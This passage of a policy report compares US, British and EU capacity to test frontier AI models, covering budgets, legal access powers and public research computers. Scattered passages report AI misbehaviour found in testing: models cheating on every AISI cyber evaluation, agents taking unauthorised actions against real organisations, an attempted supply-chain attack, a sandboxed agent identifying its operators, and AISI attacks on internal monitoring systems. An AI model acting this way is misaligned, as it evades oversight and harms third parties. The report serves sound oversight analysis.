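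Secrecy makes more sense for the test questions than for the rules of the process, because a developer could train a model on the questions and a hostile government could learn from them what US officials fear most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a simple measure of computing or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Conner points out that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. Britain has a direct interest in knowing, since the White House tried in September to put American reviewers ahead of AISI.

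Responsibility moved closer to the president in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration presented a voluntary accord with AI companies the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised this approach over regulation. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply.

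Carter (2026) reported on 4 October that Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Vance and Bessent as members. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Some work involving CAISI still reaches the public. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Others can use a benchmark to run tests, but they can't learn from it what CAISI found in a particular model.

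### Strong leverage or weak testers?

Several critics conclude that the government now controls access to frontier models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls on Anthropic served as a warning to every other developer, and that OpenAI's limited launch showed the warning had worked. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of the political divide, reaches a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted in early June that the voluntary programme would amount to compulsory approval.

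What happened in June supports this reading. Within two weeks, one leading developer withdrew its best models and another restricted its newest. Either developer would now probably hesitate to refuse the NSA a 30-day review. The government also has leverage over models already released, since Fable was public when the controls took effect.

However, this power has a weak legal basis. The executive order cites no law that would allow compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. Export controls rest on existing law, but they restrict who may use a technology and don't oblige a developer to help with tests. OpenAI cooperated in response to a request, so a company more willing to go to court, or an administration less willing to make threats, could weaken this power. The informal method also makes abuse easier. The Center for American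 Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that an administration could use the same secret process to punish a company it dislikes or favour a competitor.

Other observers emphasise the weakness of the expert testers. CAISI lost two directors in four months, can't publish its assessments and has a small fraction of its British counterpart's funding. Transformer reports that CAISI still continued its testing and research, and that it was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Much of the evidence for its lack of influence comes from anonymous sources. Some people also told the Associated Press that working more closely with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The NSA's testing is secret, so the US government as a whole may have much more testing capacity than CAISI's budget suggests, at least for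 cyberattacks.

The two readings are compatible because they describe different parts of the government. The White House can get access by pressuring developers, but that doesn't give CAISI the people or tokens to use it well. For American models, access is probably no longer the government's main shortage. A 30-day window with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would allow thorough testing, but on its 2026 budget CAISI could pay for only a few sets of week-long tests a year. More money would fix that, but it would not make officials consult the results before restricting a model.

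When power is separated from expertise, officials who don't rely on careful tests may withdraw a model that adds little to what attackers can already do, or clear one that is dangerous in ways a cyber benchmark can't detect. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision part of an arbitrary system that acts after the fact, and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The classified benchmark could make such decisions less arbitrary. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable compulsory system would need a measurable threshold, though the order rules out such a system. A threshold would help only if officials applied it consistently, which neither Congress nor the developers' competitors can check while the framework and test results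 stay secret.

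## What do testers in Britain, the EU and other countries have?

Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding that CAISI had in fiscal 2026. It tests many leading models before release, but only because developers agree to the testing. The EU AI Office has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, though it began enforcement with 36 people. An EU agency tested Claude Mythos in September, five months after Anthropic announced the model.

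### AISI's money, staff and computing

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, so Transformer's figure of almost six times is accurate. Without the federal loan, CAISI has $10 million, and AISI has nearly nine times as much.

The staffing comparison is harder to confirm. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy, operations and strategy. CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 33 people by IFP's costing. If CAISI employs roughly that many, AISI's technical staff alone is over three times as large.

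AISI's lead is likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute on 24 October, without giving a period for spending it. The money would raise AISI's yearly budget to £96 million if spread over four years, or to £186 million if spent in one.

AISI also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with many other researchers. Its published budget has no separate figure for tokens or chips. If AISI spends about 7% of its money on compute, the share used in IFP's costing, that comes to around $6 million a year. This would pay for 16 rounds of the week-long coding tests costed earlier, compared with fewer than three for CAISI. Running week-long tests in four fields on ten models would take about a sixth of AISI's budget.

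### What AISI has tested

By spring 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI was already receiving recent core frontier models, including Google DeepMind's, before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). Early access can still be short, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

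Some of AISI's access goes beyond the models. In July AISI described attacks it had staged on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI. Customers cannot buy access to those systems. AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May, covers tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards.

AISI publishes some of its results. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. AISI cautioned that this failure doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it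 got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

AISI later tested GPT-5.5, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read the records of successful runs as well as counting the successes.

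In July Britain's AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it had carried out with CAISI. The model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. A month earlier, the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own model assessments, so at least one piece of CAISI's work reached the public through AISI.

Narayan said in a parliamentary answer that AISI had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports list vulnerabilities that AISI found, which is some independent evidence that this testing is useful. But developers decide what goes into their reports. In November the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne,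 *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

AISI's own security has also failed. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. On 1 October it described security improvements and said that work remained. AISI had an earlier warning in April, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw, placed in a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it), worked out which organisation was running the test and who one of the operators was. Developers have good reason to ask how well a tester can contain a model before they share it without its safeguards.

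### Access that depends on goodwill

Developers can refuse AISI a model or stop sharing new ones, because no British law obliges them to take part. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), an MPs' report published on 18 November, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists the lack of legal powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

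SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier promise to give AISI a basis in law. That might not have closed this gap, because the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary role. In July 2026 Narayan said only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and suggested they might work inside the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a proposal for international agreement. In the meantime, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, but he did not announce a power to compel them.

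A foreign government can also interrupt British access, as the White House showed in September when it tried to put American reviewers ahead of AISI. A British law could stop developers from withholding a model from AISI while selling it in Britain, but it would offer limited protection against a foreign government. An American company under a US order not to share the model would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

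AISI has no legal powers, but it has considerable influence inside government. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister. In July the government said AISI would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reports. Burnham made his November proposals a day after AISI sent him a letter, which he published, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

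### The EU's power to demand a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is following the Act, if the documents the office has requested don't settle the question. The office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

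For either purpose, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that software uses to reach a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

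The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could cover internal signals or fine-tuning. But the article doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer could dispute how deep the access must go. It also doesn't specify who pays for the tokens.

Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers still don't have to submit each new model for public testing before release. The Act applies to models that developers supply in the EU, so a company could argue that a model it shares only with a few American partners falls outside it.

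The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's duties into more detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that sign can use the Code to show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

Under the Code, appropriate access depends on the risk and the type of test. Evaluators should have enough time, information and computing power to do long runs and repeat tests, and a version of the model with few safeguards when the test requires it. The Code's guideline is at least 20 working days for most evaluations, one of the few specific numbers it gives.

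The evaluators are usually private groups that the developer selects, so the Code doesn't give the AI Office a tester of its own. But it does help the office argue for more time, because a developer that has accepted 20 working days as reasonable for a private evaluator would struggle to argue that the AI Office needs only five.

### How an EU agency got Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix flaws in their software. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. By contrast, OpenAI was sharing its cyber model GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments in May.

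In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

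On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that ENISA and Anthropic then discussed how ENISA would keep its access secure. On 12 June, the US imposed its export controls on Anthropic.

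The Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to access, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a mid-June commentary, listed ENISA among the organisations with Mythos, but the Commission's later statement is the better evidence.

ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. A version with stronger safeguards could make the model look less capable than it is.

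The AI Act's role in this is unclear. ENISA got access to Mythos a month after enforcement began, so the threat of a formal demand may have helped. But Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before enforcement, and the end of the US controls on 1 July also removed an obstacle. OpenAI had shared a restricted model in May, when the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for refusing. The access seems to have come from negotiation, so Article 92 remains untested against a developer that refuses.

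ENISA's access also doesn't meet all of the AI Office's needs. ENISA helps European organisations defend their systems, so it mainly needs to know what the model can break into. The AI Office has to judge whether a developer is managing risks, including biological risks and loss of control, as the law requires, and it may have to defend its findings in court.

### Can the AI Office use its power?

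The AI Office's initial enforcement team had 36 people, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. The team also has work that AISI doesn't, such as checking developers' documents and preparing legal cases. A single thorough evaluation could occupy much of the team.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A year of week-long tests in four fields on ten models would cost more than that, roughly $15 million in tokens, and the contracts also have to pay for experts' time. The Commission has not published a separate compute budget for the office. Europe's public supercomputers could help the office examine open-weight models, but not closed ones.

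A small team can still make good use of legal power if it chooses its cases well. It can ask a developer for existing test records first, then pay for its own tests only where the records look weak. The prospect of an evaluation may also lead developers to test more carefully, but the threat is weaker if they know the office can afford only one or two full evaluations a year.

Politics may also make the Commission reluctant to use its powers. It has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help European companies compete, and the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. A fine or recall aimed at a leading American developer would therefore create political problems beyond testing.

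### Other countries and the international network

Several other governments have testing institutes, mostly with less money than AISI or less clearly defined access. Canada founded its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's budget. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, though such agreements don't necessarily include access to models before release.

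India has computing power but no obvious way to use it to test closed models. Its government subsidises time on more than 38,000 AI chips for startups, researchers and public bodies. A testing institute could run open-weight models on these chips, but the subsidy is mainly meant to help Indians build AI.

South Korea relies more on legislation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks and report to the government. These requirements don't amount to a programme of government tests.

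China has the strongest power over releases. Since 2023, providers of many public chatbots have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Much of this process concerns whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden content, so a model can pass without anyone measuring how well it carries out cyberattacks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects many of the institutes. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members including Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. The members mostly share methods. In 2025 a joint exercise tested agents for leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and carrying out cyberattacks, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to work on best practice.

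Shared methods save a small institute from designing every test itself and make results easier to compare. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and optstop, a tool that continues a test only where the results are not yet precise enough. To test a closed model, an institute still needs access to it and money for the tokens.

Some governments have arranged deeper sharing through bilateral agreements. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share model access as well as research, and jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release that year. AISI's May 2026 agreement with Australia is more limited, covering best practice and research findings. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries in November. He could promise its staff and methods, but sharing closed models would presumably need the developers' consent.

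### Is access worth more than legal power?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that testers get access faster through good relations with developers. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April, while ENISA was still waiting for access to Mythos in August. Much of that difference probably comes from AISI's earlier start, expertise and established agreements, since the EU had no enforceable right to Mythos during most of the wait.

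That advantage could disappear when a company expects a damaging result, because that is when voluntary access is weakest. The EU's law is meant for that situation, but it will work only if the AI Office can spot the problem and pay for a thorough test. The EU would have to build up an institute to match its legal powers, and recruiting and training testers is likely to take years. Britain already has an experienced institute and could give it legal powers, although passing a law can also be slow.

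US export controls can cut off British and European testers too, but CAISI can't compel a developer to let it run a test.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main testing body | CAISI | AISI | AI Office, with ENISA for cybersecurity |
| Budget | $10 million for fiscal 2026, or $15 million with a loan | £66 million a year (about $89 million), plus £120 million over an unstated period | No separate testing budget published; about €9 million offered for outside experts |
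| Compute | No published figure | Priority on public computers worth over £1.5 billion; token spending unpublished | No published figure for the AI Office |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements with five developers, including before release | Voluntary agreements with major developers, including before release | GPT-5.5-Cyber for the AI Office; Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for ENISA |
| Legal power to demand access | None for CAISI | None | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |

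## What do public research computers such as NAIRR and the AIRR add?

Public research computers let testers and academics run, alter and retrain open-weight models without the developer's permission. They add much less to tests of closed models, because developers keep those weights on their own machines. Britain reserves part of the AIRR for AISI, while its American counterpart, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), mainly serves universities. Isambard-AI could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models released in 2026 needed, but it would take the whole machine about a year and a half.

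### NAIRR depends on borrowed machines

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, launched NAIRR in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. NAIRR matches researchers with computers, data and software that federal agencies, universities and companies lend or donate. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

NSF announced that one contributor, the cloud company Voltage Park, had promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is enough to run 114 chips for a year and is worth about $2.5 million at the rental price used earlier. NSF says the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. If those projects had shared Voltage Park's hours equally, each would have had one chip for about seven weeks.

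Researchers apply for time on a particular machine. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* explains that they can begin with a small "startup" award to test their code and prepare a full proposal. Awards vary a lot in size, and the largest training jobs can use hundreds of chips. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to the Nobel laureate David Baker, who is training AI to model how proteins interact.

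NAIRR also gives researchers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits let them test closed models, but only as a paying customer could, after release and with safeguards on. The companies being studied supply this access and could withdraw it.

NAIRR's total funding is hard to calculate because so much of it comes as computer time. The House passed a fiscal 2026 spending bill with $30 million in new money for NAIRR, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. In its January 2023 report, the federal task force that designed NAIRR had proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year.

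In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's tasks include running a single national portal, coordinating the organisations that lend resources and supporting users (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award averages $7 million a year and does not pay for chips. NSF's call for proposals ruled out spending it on research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

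NAIRR's legal footing is also weak. The pilot followed an executive order by President Biden, and it kept running after President Trump revoked that order, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

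The CREATE AI Act would write NAIRR into law. The House science committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, warned that without such a resource, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

A law would protect NAIRR if another order were revoked, but it would not necessarily fund it. The House bill would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), from the computing researchers' association CRA, warned that NSF would have to take money from its other work if Congress provided none, and that private donations were unlikely to fill the gap.

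The most useful part of the bill for government testing may be a small provision that would open NAIRR to researchers at federal agencies and create AI testbeds with NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This could give CAISI access to public computing that doesn't depend on its own budget, although the bill doesn't reserve any particular amount of computing time for it.

### Britain owns its machines

The AIRR's largest machine is Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The AIRR also began with a smaller machine, Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel chips. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). A new machine there,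 Zenith, officially launched in June, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith for applicants but doesn't mention Dawn.

The government plans to expand the AIRR 20-fold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, using the fast, low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. The government has set aside over £1 billion for the expansion and expects to spend more than £300 million of it in 2029. It plans to rent some of the capacity from cloud companies.

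Progress so far is modest. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial map, counted 22 AI exaFLOPS in mid-2026, with 21 from Isambard-AI and one from Dawn. If the Cambridge upgrade raised Dawn to six, the total would be about 27, or 6% of the target. The AIRR would still have to double every year until 2030 to reach the target.

The budget looks tight but not impossible. Isambard-AI cost almost £11 million per AI exaFLOPS. At that price, another 400 exaFLOPS would cost about £4.3 billion, so the price would have to fall by roughly three-quarters to fit the budget. If chips keep giving 49% more performance for the same money each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2023, that would take a little under four years. This would explain why the government is leaving so much of the spending until 2029. Testers will therefore have to wait several years for most of the extra capacity.

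The rest of Europe already has larger public machines. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses chips from the same family. It belongs to EuroHPC, a partnership that buys supercomputers for its member countries to share. Britain is a member, and its researchers can apply for time on some of these machines.

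### Who gets time on Isambard-AI?

Most public calls for time on the AIRR now favour science that uses AI over research on AI itself. In June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) still listed fundamental AI research and national security among its four priorities. That November, the government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) invited proposals on AI for science. The largest call of 2026 named materials, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery".

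The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, with between 50,000 and 1.4 million for each project. Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, and officials use the reviews to sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first. Officials partly use a lottery to choose between proposals that are about equally good. Winners receive computing time but no funding.

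A safety researcher could apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms, but the reviewers also score how well a proposal fits the priority areas. A study of whether a model hides its abilities would compete with proposals on cancer and fusion that fit those areas more closely. The smallest route may suit such work better because it accepts projects that benchmark algorithms. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, offers 10,000 GPU-hours on either machine through this route.

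AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls. An April 2024 slide in the files of STFC (2024), a British research council, showed the institute among the bodies with a say in how Isambard's capacity was shared out. The government's 2025 roadmap guaranteed AISI a dedicated track for evaluating models, attacking their safeguards and analysing frontier risks. AISI decides how to divide that time.

The government hasn't published the size of the track. Even a 1% share of Isambard-AI would provide about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, worth $1.2 million at $2.50 an hour. That is slightly more than the $1 million that IFP estimates CAISI could spend on all its compute in fiscal 2026.

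AISI could also get more of the machine in an emergency. The rules of the 2026 call let officials pause other users for "urgent national requirements", and the roadmap gives security scenarios as an example. If someone published the weights of a dangerous model, AISI could in principle have thousands of chips within days, whereas CAISI would have to rent them or ask another agency.

### What an award buys

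GPU-hours are easier to judge as a number of chips running for a year, or as time on all of Isambard-AI:

| Use | GPU-hours | Chips for a year | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest AIRR route | 10,000 | 1 | Under 2 hours |
| Smallest project in the 2026 call | 50,000 | 6 | 9 hours |
| Most that one Sovereign AI startup can get | 1 million | 114 | 8 days |
| Largest project in the 2026 call | 1.4 million | 160 | 11 days |
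| Whole 2026 call | 8 million | 913 | 61 days |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 70 million | 8,000 | 536 days |

The last row needs some explanation. Isambard-AI's advertised 21 AI exaFLOPS counts 8-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. A cautious estimate for training uses the chips' speed with 16-bit numbers and no skipping, which engineers call dense 16-bit speed. Nvidia rates each chip at about 990 trillion such operations a second, which gives 5.4 exaFLOPS for the whole machine. Chips in a large training run also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the calculation assumes that they reach 40% of that speed:

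time = 10^26 / (5,448 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 46 million seconds ≈ 536 days

Using the advertised 21 exaFLOPS instead, again at 40%, would give an estimate of about four and a half months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as some developers do, could cut the true time to about nine months at best. JUPITER would need about four months for the 16-bit run. An AIRR that was 20 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic could finish in 27 days, but the 2030 target counts AI exaFLOPS, and new chips often gain more speed at low precision than at 16-bit.

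### Could a government train its own frontier model?

A training run of 10^26 operations is large by recent standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute were usually too high. Isambard-AI is therefore closer to the scale of a frontier training run than a comparison with Colossus 2 suggests.

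However, Britain couldn't build a model like Claude just by matching the number of operations used to train it. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, while still calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret, and a team without them would get a weaker model from the same compute. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and training data before the final run starts.

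The run would also use as much time as 50 of the largest awards in the 2026 call. No other scientist could use the machine for a year and a half, and companies would probably have released several better models by the end.

Even a successful run would do little for oversight. The government could examine its own model completely, but its findings might not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose developers use different data and training methods. A country might want its own model for other reasons, such as avoiding dependence on foreign companies. But the same GPU-hours would be more useful for checking someone else's model if they went to many small experiments.

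The computing needed for a small model follows from a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, or about 15,000 GPU-hours at the same 40% efficiency. The largest award in the 2026 call would be enough to train more than 90 such models. Researchers could vary the data or training slightly for each one and see which changes make a model deceptive or make its safeguards easier to remove. They can't run this kind of experiment on a company's finished model, however much access they have. However, a model with 7 billion weights may not behave like one a hundred times larger.

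### What safety researchers have done with public computers

The best documented safety work linked to the British machines concerns open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and elsewhere, tested whether a developer can make a model harder to misuse by removing information about dangerous biology from its training data. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

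The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of such tampering and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection against a user who can look up the missing facts.

By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about nine GPU-hours. Even if real runs are several times less efficient, the smallest AIRR award would cover hundreds of attempts. Such tests matter because an attacker could afford the same amount of computing.

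Only part of this work used the public machine. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs that EleutherAI used to develop its filters, and the tampering experiments ran on "the Isambard compute cluster", which may mean Isambard-AI or one of its sister machines.

AISI also shares its computing with outsiders. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from the research group Geodesic Research, thanks AISI for time on Isambard and says the work was possible "only" because of it. The paper studies midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning where outsiders with ordinary access to a closed model can't intervene. The group still used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade answers, so even research on a public machine can depend on AI companies.

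In the United States, NSF lists "interpretability, security and trust" among NAIRR's goals. AI safety was already a theme of the first 35 awards in May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Later projects on safety or evaluation include:

- **Hidden flaws in AI-written code.** A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate a coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal. The team found that this was a real risk.
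- **Compressed models.** Doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois, to check whether language models stay accurate and trustworthy after compression, as NCSA, the centre that runs the machine, describes. Compressed models need fewer chips, so more people can run them.
- **Model internals.** The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University also uses DeltaAI. It lets researchers elsewhere study the computations inside large models without owning the chips to run them.
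- **Spatial reasoning.** A Cornell team built KnotGym, in which AI systems tie and untie virtual ropes. They did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.

The Northeastern project is probably the most useful to government testers. Methods for detecting lies from a model's internals are still unreliable on new kinds of lies. To improve these methods, researchers need practice on many models, which for now have to be open-weight.

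These projects mostly produce methods and warnings that a testing body can use later. None of them measured how dangerous the newest closed models are. Their work is valuable, but researchers need money for salaries as well as free GPU-hours to do it. Since April 2025, NSF has cancelled many grants in a campaign against work that officials considered too focused on diversity. The cancelled grants included some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive.

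### Why open-weight models suit public machines

A testing body that downloads a model's weights can keep the same version for years and repeat an experiment exactly, whereas a company can update or withdraw a closed model at any time. The developer can't see the testers' questions, which matters if they contain secrets. Testers also get full white-box access, though usually not the training data or the developer's internal test reports.

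Running such a model takes few chips. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 could just hold the model, and 16 would leave room for the text it is working on. One copy of the model can work on many tasks at once, and the smallest AIRR award would run those 16 chips for 26 days.

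Renting 16 chips for a year would cost about $350,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Even CAISI could afford that, so a testing body doesn't need a national supercomputer to run open-weight models. The large machines matter more for retraining those models, training families of small ones, or running thousands of long agent tests in a short time.

The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail closed frontier models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so testers can use them to study slightly older abilities in far more depth than a company would allow. Testers can also use them to prepare tools and tests, so that they waste less of the short time they get when a developer gives them a new model.

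The delay makes open-weight models a poor source of early warning. A government that had tested only these models might have learned about Claude Mythos Preview's abilities months after Anthropic's customers did. Models with similar scores may also have quite different safeguards and tendencies, so a test of DeepSeek's model can't show whether OpenAI's would try to deceive its users.

Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and a criminal can run a copy without any company watching. A public research computer lets a government regularly check how dangerous the newest open models are.

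More chips make almost no difference to testing closed models, which run on their developers' servers. Even with all of Isambard-AI to itself, AISI could not run a closed model there unless the developer agreed to place the model's weights on it.

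## Does it matter whose machines the tests run on?

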